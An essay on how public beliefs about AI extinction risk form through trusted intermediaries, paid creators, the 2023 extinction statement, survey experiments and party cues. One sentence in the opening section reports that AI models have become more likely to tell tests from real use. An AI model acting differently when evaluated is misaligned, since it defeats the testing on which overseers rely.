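# How public beliefs about AI risk form through trusted intermediaries and sponsored content

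## How people form beliefs about a risk they cannot check themselves

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause severe harm, up to the loss of human control over it or the extinction of humanity, and people disagree widely about how likely that is. Hardly anyone outside the field can investigate this directly, so most people take their view from a trusted intermediary, a person or outlet whose word they accept on a matter they cannot check. Scientists, politicians and journalists have long been intermediaries on technical subjects. Creators, who make online videos or posts for a regular audience, are now intermediaries too.

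Some of these intermediaries take money from organizations with a stake in what the public believes about AI risk. AI safety groups, which work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, have sponsored creators who discuss those risks. Pro-industry groups have also paid for messages, sometimes without the audience's knowledge. Sponsored content is content that someone other than its maker has wholly or partly paid for, and disclosure means telling the audience about the payment. How much the payment matters depends on how people form beliefs about a risk they cannot check themselves.

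### Why beliefs about AI risk rest on testimony

People ordinarily rely on other people's word. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) remarked that he believed many things for which he had no evidence himself. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, discusses this remark and the reason for it, which is that the world is too large, and one person's time and intellect too limited, to gather the evidence for everything. The handbook chapter *Trust in Science* adds that person A depends on person B in this way when B has the evidence and A does better to rely on B than to rely on herself or spend the time and effort to understand what B knows.

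People can roughly check what they are told about medicines or bridges by seeing whether patients recover and bridges stand. The gravest harms that people fear from AI lie in the future, so there are no past cases to consult. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and an international writing team, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Researchers still understand little of how the models work inside. Tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use, and models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Developers also have reasons to withhold important information, so even a trained outsider would see only part of the evidence.

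Deferring to experts does not produce an answer either, because they disagree widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk (2026) calculated in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

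In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue against asking researchers for a probability, because it treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked 4,260 AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (about 11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

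The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about alignment and control (whether AI will follow human values and stay under human direction) as a separate category, at 4%, and their response rate was 7.6%. But a communicator can truthfully cite either survey alone. "AI researchers put the risk at 16% on average" and "only 3% of AI researchers worry most about existential risk" leave very different impressions, and a listener who hears one will rarely hear the other.

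People cannot get around the experts by asking a chatbot either. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers train the models, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. If so, a chatbot is another intermediary that passes on expert opinion with most of the disagreement removed.

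A layperson can usually ask whether an expert's earlier predictions came true, whether other experts agree, and whether the expert stands to gain. Hardwig's description of a layperson's reliance on experts as blind therefore seems too strong. On extinction from AI, though, the first two questions help little. Somebody may have a good record of forecasting AI progress, but nobody has a record of forecasting this kind of catastrophe, and other experts can be found to support almost any estimate of the risk. The speaker's interests are one of the few things an outsider can still hope to assess, so hidden payment is a bigger problem here than on a subject with better checks.

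### How messages reach people, and which ones they accept

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz developed the best-known early account of how intermediaries work, the two-step flow, in which ideas often pass from the mass media to opinion leaders and from them to people who are less active in public affairs. An opinion leader is a trusted intermediary who passes on and interprets information for a group of followers. Katz recalled in *His Master's Voice* (2022) that the hypothesis grew out of a suspicion that these everyday leaders were better-informed consumers of political news than the people they influenced. In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), he reviewed the follow-up studies and concluded that they had largely corroborated the hypothesis and considerably refined it.

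On this account, a news report about AI risk changes few minds by itself. It has more effect once someone people already listen to has explained it, and different explainers may interpret it quite differently. Sponsors therefore have good reason to target the explainers. This was impractical in Lazarsfeld's day because the explainers were ordinary people scattered through the population, and nobody could hire them in bulk. A creator with a million subscribers does a similar job in public and sells advertising, so a sponsor can now pay one explainer to reach a large audience.

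The political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), gave politicians, experts and other prominent figures a much larger role. As the Niskanen Center's *How to Change Public Opinion* summarizes the theory, the political messages that count come from elite discourse and not from personal influence. Zaller called his theory the Receive-Accept-Sample model, and the teaching handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* sets out its rules:

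- **Receive.** The more closely people follow an issue, the more messages about it they take in and understand.
- **Accept.** People resist a message that clashes with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash.
- **Sample.** Most people have no fixed opinion waiting for the pollster. They put one together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind most easily.

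People use elite cues, which are signals of where prominent figures stand, as a shortcut to an opinion. These cues often let them notice when a claim conflicts with their own side's view. A person who knows nothing about AI but knows which politicians support regulating it can still tell which position their side takes.

The model predicts that when prominent figures agree, the people who pay most attention should move furthest toward the shared view. When the figures divide by party, these attentive people should divide too, while the inattentive hardly move. Simpler accounts of influence do not predict this pattern. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, gives the example of American liberals during the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war because only the louder, pro-war message reached them. Highly informed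 liberals had also picked up a newer antiwar message, and they turned against the war. It is hard to see why the two groups would have moved in opposite directions at the same time if each had simply been reasoning its way to a conclusion.

Zaller's other example is the federal budget deficit. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call it a very important problem in 2007, under a Republican president, and Republicans were more likely to do so in 2011, under a Democratic one. The gap was widest among the best informed. If the model holds for AI, public opinion should stay loosely held as long as the parties have no clear positions. Once they take clear positions, polarization (a widening gap between the two parties' supporters) could set in quickly, beginning with the people who follow politics most closely.

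Zaller himself has withdrawn parts of the 1992 book that set out the model. In the book, he argued that science-minded experts start new policy ideas and parties then spread them. He now thinks these ideas come mainly from interest groups, activists and political intellectuals, who fight their way into a party and change what it stands for. On abortion, some well-informed partisans who cared about the issue changed parties instead of changing their minds. Zaller also accepts evidence that voters repeat their leaders' positions in surveys without basing their votes on them. *The RAS Model*, which tested the model on Canada's 1988 election, found little support for it, especially for the idea that acceptance depends on the combination of people's leanings and political awareness. It suggested that when a campaign debates an issue as hotly as this one debated free trade, everyone who hears the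 parties' messages can connect them to their own values.

There is strong evidence that leaders can change people's survey answers, but much weaker evidence that the new answers guide behavior. A jump in the polls after a politician's remark about AI may therefore reflect little more than a change in what people say.

Neither account deals much with how an audience judges the speaker's motives. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, by the marketing scholars Friestad and Wright (1994), focuses on this. In this model, people learn over time what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and they draw on this persuasion knowledge to cope with each new attempt. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes it as familiarity with common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve by them. A viewer who realizes that a creator's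 friendly aside is an advertisement interprets the same words differently.

This defense works only if viewers notice that someone is trying to persuade them. The theory therefore predicts that people will treat an undisclosed advertisement as ordinary speech and will judge it differently if it is disclosed. Their judgment need not be harsher, since someone who understands a tactic may also think it is fair. Experiments on the effects of disclosure have had mixed results.

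### What an endorsement is worth when the speaker may be paid

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates what is at stake for a listener who reasons carefully.

Suppose a listener gives a claim about AI risk a 30% chance of being true. An independent source endorses such a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, while a paid source endorses it either way. Out of 100 such claims, 30 are true and 70 are false. The independent source endorses 24 of the true ones and 14 of the false ones, so about 63% of the claims it endorses (24 of 38) are true. The paid source endorses all 100, of which 30 are true, so its endorsement should leave the listener's estimate at 30%.

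| What the listener knows about the source | True claims endorsed (of 30) | False claims endorsed (of 70) | Belief after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is independent | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| There is an even chance that it is paid | 27 | 42 | 39% |
| It is paid | 30 | 70 | 30% |

In the middle row, 39% is much closer to 30% than to 63% because paid sources endorse every claim, while independent ones endorse only 38 in 100. An endorsement is therefore evidence that the source is paid, and it raises the chance of that from 50% to about 72%.

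When a sponsor hides its payment for an endorsement, a trusting listener's belief in the claim rises from 30% to 63%, whether the claim is true or false. The endorsement justifies none of that increase.

Suspicion also hurts speakers who did nothing wrong. Once listeners think that any given source has an even chance of being paid, an honest independent speaker can bring their belief only to 39%, 24 points lower than without the suspicion. Saying "nobody paid me" hardly helps, because a speaker with a secret sponsor can say the same. Independent speakers, including those who agree with the sponsor, therefore have their own reason to want payments disclosed.

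### Buying an opinion and amplifying one

Money probably often doesn't decide what a source says, although the example assumes it does. A creator with a reputation to protect may refuse to make a claim that seems false, in which case even a paid endorsement carries some information. More importantly, a sponsor seldom needs to change anyone's mind. It can find people who already agree and pay them to make more or better videos, or to reach a larger audience. This mostly changes whose views reach an audience and has less effect on what anyone says.

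Amplification is easier to defend. The creator is sincere and can truthfully say that nobody dictated the script. If the claim is true and the media have neglected it, funding the creator may leave the public better informed. Both AI safety groups and AI companies can make this argument about the creators they fund.

A sincere endorsement can still be weak evidence. With the same numbers, a sponsor might look at ten independent creators, pick one who sincerely endorses the claim, and promote only that creator. If the claim is true, at least one of the ten will almost certainly endorse it. If it is false, the chance that at least one does is still about 89%. A listener who knows how the sponsor chose, and hears nothing from the other nine, should therefore raise their belief in the claim only from 30% to about 32%. If the same listener had heard all ten and only two had endorsed the claim,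 their belief would have dropped to almost zero.

The calculation assumes that the ten creators judge independently. Real creators watch one another and read the same few sources, so their ten endorsements would carry less weight than the calculation implies. It also applies only to a listener who finds the creator through the sponsor's promotion. A longtime subscriber would have heard the same opinion anyway and can still give it full weight. Both see the same "paid" label, which doesn't show whether the creator held the view before being paid or how many other creators the sponsor passed over.

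## Expert warnings and the 2023 statement on extinction risk

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word warning: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

### A sentence that rivals could sign

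Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the one-sentence statement went first to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google so that he could speak more freely about AI's dangers. It then went to several of the big AI companies, where some employees also signed it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private.

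Hendrycks kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about which risks mattered and what to do about them. He thought a list of 30 possible interventions would dilute the message. Two months earlier, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 people signed that letter, but few worked at the leading AI companies.

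The company heads signed the new statement because its demands were much more modest. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the statement did not explain what the risks were, how severe they were, or who should do what about them. People could therefore sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%, and whether they wanted government licenses for AI companies or wanted to stop them altogether.

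The sentence itself said little, so its force came from who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives no argument that AI could cause extinction, but it describes the signatories at length. They included people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, three winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honor), and the two most cited computer scientists, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Center said it had verified each signature by email or personal contact. It also noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

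The press release's headline went further than the signatories had, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside nuclear war, which is a claim about where to direct effort. Someone can hold that view and still think nuclear war is much more likely than extinction from AI.

Some signatories also had authority from other fields. When Fortune (2023) asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben why he had signed, he said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might address one such challenge in time. That is a sensible reason to take a warning seriously, but it isn't evidence about AI. McKibben, like the public, seems to have been trusting people who knew more.

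### What the public made of it

Most Americans agreed with the statement in polls. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, polled 2,407 US adults for the research organization Rethink Priorities within days of the statement's release. They estimated that 59% of the population agreed and 26% disagreed. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite two later surveys with the same wording. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

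The June poll did not vary whether people learned who had signed, so it can't show how much of the agreement was deference to experts. Rethink Priorities asked in both April and June how much people worried about AI in daily life, which allows a rough comparison of worry before and after the statement. The share who worried at most a little was 71% in April and 68% in June. A person picked at random from June would have had about a 52% chance of being more worried than one picked at random from April. Many respondents may never have heard of the statement, but if it had alarmed the country, the June answers should have shown some sign of it.

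Opinions about extinction itself were loosely held. When asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, people gave a median of 15% and a mean of 26%, although the most common answer was around 1%. In the earlier survey, which offered words instead of numbers, an estimated 66% of the population thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". People were probably assembling answers on the spot, as most people do in Zaller's model, and being influenced by the question's format. It is hard to believe that so many changed their minds in the few weeks between the surveys.

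Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among the 31% who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said AI was not a threat yet. Many objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war. Some of them still wanted AI monitored or regulated, so disagreeing often meant less opposition than it seemed to. Others judged the danger by products they knew, and one complained that Siri could not reliably take down a text message. None of the themes Rethink Priorities lists concerns the signatories' motives, which dominated the argument among journalists.

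Agreement with the warnings has not made AI a priority for voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk mobilized people least in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children mobilized people most.

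### Whether an expert's word changes minds

A poll taken only after a warning can't show the warning's effect. Greg Kestin and Nate Soares came somewhat closer to measuring it by surveying an audience before and after it heard one. In March 2026, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then raised counterarguments in a conversation with him that lasted about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

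About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, rose from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The movement came mostly from people who knew less about the subject:

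| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers had the most to learn and were also the least equipped to notice a weak argument. The survey can't separate these two explanations. The last row is based on two people who lowered their estimates, so it is weak evidence about experts.

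This result has bigger problems as evidence of persuasion. Soares, the speaker, and Kestin, the moderator, also wrote the study. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its average estimate was already about 50% before anyone spoke, compared with 16% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The Harvard question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably pushed answers up. The study had no control group. Some people may have raised their answers because they felt the occasion called for it, and nobody knows what the same audience would have said after an hour with an equally fluent skeptic.

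The research group AI Impacts got a different result from a study that included a control. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, it surveyed around 570 people across four polls. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments (one of which served as the control), and then estimated it again. In the first poll, they lowered their estimates much more often than they raised them. The two studies differ too much for a clean comparison, but the AI Impacts result makes it harder to assume that hearing the case for AI risk reliably raises people's estimates.

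Neither study varied who was speaking. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) did, but it tested messages about AI's effects on the environment. In this preregistered experiment, 2,142 Americans read either nothing or a short positive or negative text from a scientist or a news outlet. They then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100.

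The content of the texts had a large effect on the rating, while the messenger had very little. Positive texts raised the rating by about 21 points and negative ones lowered it by about 29. A positive text raised it by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from the news. A negative text lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from the news. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the messenger made a detectable difference to only one, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, that difference could easily be due to chance.

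This is decent evidence that attaching the word "scientist" to a message adds little, but it is weaker evidence about the 2023 statement. The news texts reported scientists' findings, so readers in both groups were ultimately relying on scientists. Neither messenger was famous or had an obvious stake in the answer. The texts also gave readers facts about energy use to think about, whereas the statement gave them almost nothing except the signatories' names. The speaker's identity could matter more when readers have so little else to go on, but this experiment did not test that.

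### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Some critics accept that extinction warnings persuade people but object that they draw attention away from other concerns. A *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, called existential-risk narratives "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of the risks AI poses today.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe reduce concern about present harms, in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about catastrophe raised people's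 ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people in every group rated as the more likely danger.

In the second experiment, however, the catastrophic headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The effect narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The results count strongly against the idea that ordinary readers can worry about only one kind of AI risk at a time. But the critics' complaint is largely about legislators' limited hours and newspapers' limited space. A survey experiment can't show whether a parliament that spends a week on extinction would otherwise have spent it on discrimination.

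### Why consensus messages fit AI poorly

One well-tested way climate communicators use expert opinion is to tell people that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested this message on 10,527 people. The message raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation, but it moved their own beliefs about climate change by only a tenth of one or less. This means that a random person who had read the message would give a higher estimate of scientific agreement than a random person who had not about 63% of the time, but would hold a stronger belief in climate change only about 52% or 53% of the time. Two earlier meta-analyses, which pooled many experiments, had found effects of similar size.

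Većkalov and colleagues found no direct effect on support for public action. A newer meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), concluded that highlighting the consensus does increase that support. In the model it tested, people first correct their view of what scientists think, which slightly changes their own beliefs and worries, and those changes then affect which policies they support. Small effects can still matter if a message is cheap and reaches millions of people.

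Consensus messaging can work for AI when there is a consensus to report, or when people believe there is one. Consensus messages increased support for AI in two preregistered experiments reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026). Extinction is a much harder case. The climate figure is a share of a defined group, so people can see from it how many scientists disagree. The 2023 statement lists only people who agreed to sign. It does not show how many declined or what the rest of the field thought, so its 350 signatures are compatible with either a large majority or a small minority. The 2023 survey of AI researchers did cover a defined group, but their estimates varied too widely to produce a comparable figure.

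A consensus message also works by correcting people who underestimate how much scientists agree, but the public may not underestimate expert concern about AI. The public's median estimate of 15% in June 2023 was above the researchers' median of 5%, even though the researchers' question was broader and had no deadline. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public on 71 scenarios, most of them far removed from extinction, and found that the experts saw less risk and more benefit. Accurately reporting researchers' views might therefore reassure the average person.

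Advocates of AI safety can reply that many AI researchers are the wrong experts to consult. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that those least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the arguments might make them worry more, or people who already worry might be more likely to read the arguments. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which explanation is right, and until that is known, nobody can say whose consensus the public should hear about.

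### The charge that the warnings serve the industry

Some of the experts also run AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), published on the day of the statement, reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center's funding opaque and speculated that the campaign was linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The article noted that social media companies had previously asked for regulation and then gained a say when legislators wrote the laws. The newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for someone in the position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, because it advertises how powerful the product is.

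*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes the fullest version of the charge. Tobacco companies fought regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of present harm. AI companies, Kayser-Bril argues, draw attention to future catastrophe instead, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only its makers can control AI. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the 2023 statement and moments later praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

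That sequence fits the charge, but it would also fit a politician who was sincerely worried about extinction and, separately, about European competitiveness. Kayser-Bril offers no direct evidence of a plan and thinks it more likely that executives simply noticed that the story worked. The essay also treats the March 2023 pause letter as part of the industry's strategy, because none of the executives behind it stopped work. This is a fair point against Elon Musk, who was soon reported to be backing a rival to ChatGPT. It does not apply to the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed that letter.

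Altman's conduct is better evidence for the critics' view. According to DW, while he was calling for regulation, he threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned rules, and later softened the threat. Supporting regulation in general while resisting a particular law is much what the critics would predict, though he might also simply think it is a bad law.

The main reply to the charge that extinction warnings serve the AI industry is that many of the people who give them want limits that would cost the industry dearly. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed both the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* and the pause letter. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who also signed the statement, later founded a nonprofit that supports an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on AI development. Hinton gave up his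 job at Google. It is hard to see what any of them gained by making AI companies look powerful. Meta's absence from the signatories also weakens the charge, since a warning that plainly helped the whole industry should have attracted all the large companies. Even the company heads fit the charge less well now, because in September 2026 several of them called for a slowdown.

The critics may therefore be right about some signatories and wrong about most. An outsider who distrusts the executives can ignore their signatures and still consider those of Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 AI professors. A signature is weak evidence of anyone's motives, because signing required no sacrifice. The specific rules a signatory has since supported or opposed are better evidence.

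## Experiments on party cues, news coverage and views of AI

In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a news outlet delivered a message about AI. But neither messenger belonged to a political party. The messenger might matter more if it were a party leader, whom supporters and opponents already trust to very different degrees.

A party cue is an elite cue that comes from a political party or its leaders. Political scientists have measured the effects of party cues in many survey experiments, mostly on issues other than AI. The main experiments on AI took place before the parties had taken clear positions on it, so predicting what will happen once they do requires combining evidence from both sets of experiments.

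### How a party cue experiment works

In a party cue experiment, the researcher asks everyone the same question about a policy but randomly varies what they are first told about a party's or leader's position. The control group is told nothing about it. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in every other way, so any sizable difference in their answers can be attributed to the cue.

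The researcher then calculates the effect separately for each party's supporters. Suppose a Democratic leader endorses a policy, and support rises by ten points among Democrats and falls by ten among Republicans. The cue has widened the gap between them by 20 points. If support rises by ten points in both parties, the cue has persuaded people without widening the gap, which political scientists call moving in parallel.

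Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, found both patterns in ten experiments on COVID-19 with 85,191 American respondents. In October 2020, they asked people how likely they would be to get a vaccine approved through a fast-track process, and randomly varied who had endorsed it. Later experiments tested official guidance and plain facts.

| Message | Who was asked | Average change (points) | Pattern by party |
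|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump endorses the vaccine (October 2020) | All adults | −9 | Down among Democrats, up among strong Republicans |
| Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist, endorses it (October 2020) | All adults | +6 | Similar in both parties |
| Joe Biden endorses it (spring 2021) | Unvaccinated adults | −10 | Down in both parties |
| The public health agency recommends a mask rule (June 2021) | All adults | +6 | Similar in both parties |
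| Facts about a winter surge and boosters (late 2022) | Vaccinated adults without a booster | +8 | Similar in both parties |

The pool of participants changed between these experiments. By spring 2021, nearly half of American adults had received at least one dose, and the researchers tested Biden's endorsement only on those who had not. Among them, 79% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans still said they were likely to get the vaccine. But they were not a cross-section of either party, so the result may not show how Democrats in general respond to a Democratic president. The comparison between Trump and Fauci is cleaner because the researchers tested both endorsements on random groups from the same survey.

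### Whether people move away from the other party's leaders

Trump's endorsement made Democrats less favorable toward the vaccine. On other questions, people have moved toward the position of the opposing party's leader. The political scientists Anthony Fowler and William Howell found this in an experiment that Hertz (2021) repeated in *How Sensitive are Partisans to Out-Party Cues?* Hertz told 1,210 Democrats and Republicans the current federal minimum wage and the wages that Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic leader, and Mitch McConnell, a Republican leader, supposedly favored. Each leader had three possible positions, making nine combinations.

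People wanted a minimum wage 22 cents higher for every extra dollar that a party leader favored, whether the leader belonged to their own party or the other one. Among Republicans, Pelosi's position had a clear effect (29 cents per dollar), but McConnell's did not.

People may simply have been influenced by the numbers, which would explain why both leaders had the same effect. Someone unsure what the minimum wage should be might move toward any figure on the screen, whoever's name is next to it. This explanation fits less well with the question about national security spending, where people followed their own leader and ignored the other one, though this pattern appeared only after Hertz removed extreme answers.

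The vaccine and wage results may both be right, because people can draw different conclusions from a leader's support. When a president endorses a fast-tracked vaccine weeks before an election, an opponent may reasonably suspect that it was rushed for political reasons. Pelosi's support for a $15 minimum wage gives a Republican no comparable reason to think that $15 is the wrong amount. If so, a president's assurance that AI is safe might make opponents more suspicious, while both sides might be willing to consider a specific proposal, such as a testing rule for large models.

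Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is a closer parallel to AI because it is also new and technical. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* compared messengers from people's own party with messengers from the other party. The messenger's party affected trust in the messenger much more than support for the technology. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a fellow Republican 1.03 points more than a Democrat, but their support was only 0.37 points higher. For Democrats, the differences were 1.26 and 0.41 points. The comparison can't show whether people were drawn to their own party's messengers or put off by the other party's.

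### When party cues are strong

In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and Mckay (2026) tried to explain why party cues matter much more in some settings than in others. In two large experiments, they found that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not. Barber and Pope surveyed the same people twice and found that party cues moved them less on issues they considered important.

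Both findings suggest that party cues on AI risk could be strong, because most people know little about proposed AI rules and few voters treat AI as a priority. The finding about effort also means that asking people to think carefully won't protect them much from these cues if they have no information about the rules to consider.

But experiments may exaggerate the effect of party cues, since they show people a leader's position that they might never have noticed otherwise. *Do voters follow?* surveyed Norwegians in four waves before, during and after their government's 2014 proposal to ban street begging. Party cues had modest effects, and when a party changed its position, its voters did not automatically follow. Supporters of different parties mostly moved in the same direction.

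Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which people followed their party's endorsement significantly less when they learned that lobbying by interest groups and campaign donors had led the party to take that position. People who take their party's word on a policy seem to assume that the party chose it for good reasons, and learning about the influence of lobbyists and donors undermines that assumption. This is some evidence that disclosing who funds a position can affect how people respond to it, even when the speaker is on their own side.

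### AI messages without a party label

Researchers testing messages about AI have usually left out party cues, so their experiments show how people respond to the content alone.

The most thorough of these studies began in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when only 15% of the participants were familiar with it. Two political scientists wanted to know whether people's views on using algorithms in government depended more on their own experience of AI or on what they read about it. They hired American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and surveyed them three times. They invited 2,375 people, and 1,502 completed the final survey.

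To test the effect of experience, the researchers told some workers that an algorithm had assigned them their task and others that a named member of staff had. Some workers got the better-paid task they wanted and others were turned down for it, although the work was the same. To test the effect of information, the researchers had workers rate the tone of eight expert comments as their task. Each worker's comments were mostly favorable to AI, mostly unfavorable to it, or about fashion. Four to seven days later, the workers received a survey that appeared to come from a different employer. It asked whether algorithms should replace human officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols, who gets food stamps and who gets parole.

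Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to these views, even among workers it had turned down. Yet workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the job. They seem not to have connected their own treatment with what governments should do.

Information did change workers' views on using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. Those who had read favorable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion group to support it, and those who had read unfavorable comments were 8 points less likely. Skeptics became more favorable after reading about the benefits, and supporters less favorable after reading about the risks. Views on using AI in decisions about parole and restraining orders hardly changed.

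Before the experiment, Democrats and Republicans held similar views on these questions. The researchers thought this might be why people were so open to persuasion, and warned that the openness might not last. The results concern fairly ordinary algorithms in public offices, so they are weaker evidence about how people would respond to claims about human extinction.

News-style messages have similar effects. In a German experiment with 862 people, those who read an article stressing AI's progress trusted AI more than those who read one stressing its risks. For their experiments on AI catastrophe, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that none would stand out ideologically. Actual coverage is less uniform. A study of outlets including CNN, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Post*, reported by Defense One (2023), found that liberal-leaning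 media were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones. Americans who follow different outlets may therefore have been receiving different messages about AI before they heard any party leader's view of it.

Testing whether people reject a warning about AI because of its content or its source requires an experiment that varies both. Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed one in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*. In a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is recorded in advance), they randomly varied what a representative sample of Americans read about AI and who delivered it. The messages covered racial bias in decisions, automation of jobs, and the social effects of chatbots, and the experiment measured support for regulating AI. Their summary describes the design but not the results.

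### Political statements in three countries

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They noted that parties and their leaders had not taken strong positions on AI, and wanted to know whether voters would respond if politicians raised the subject.

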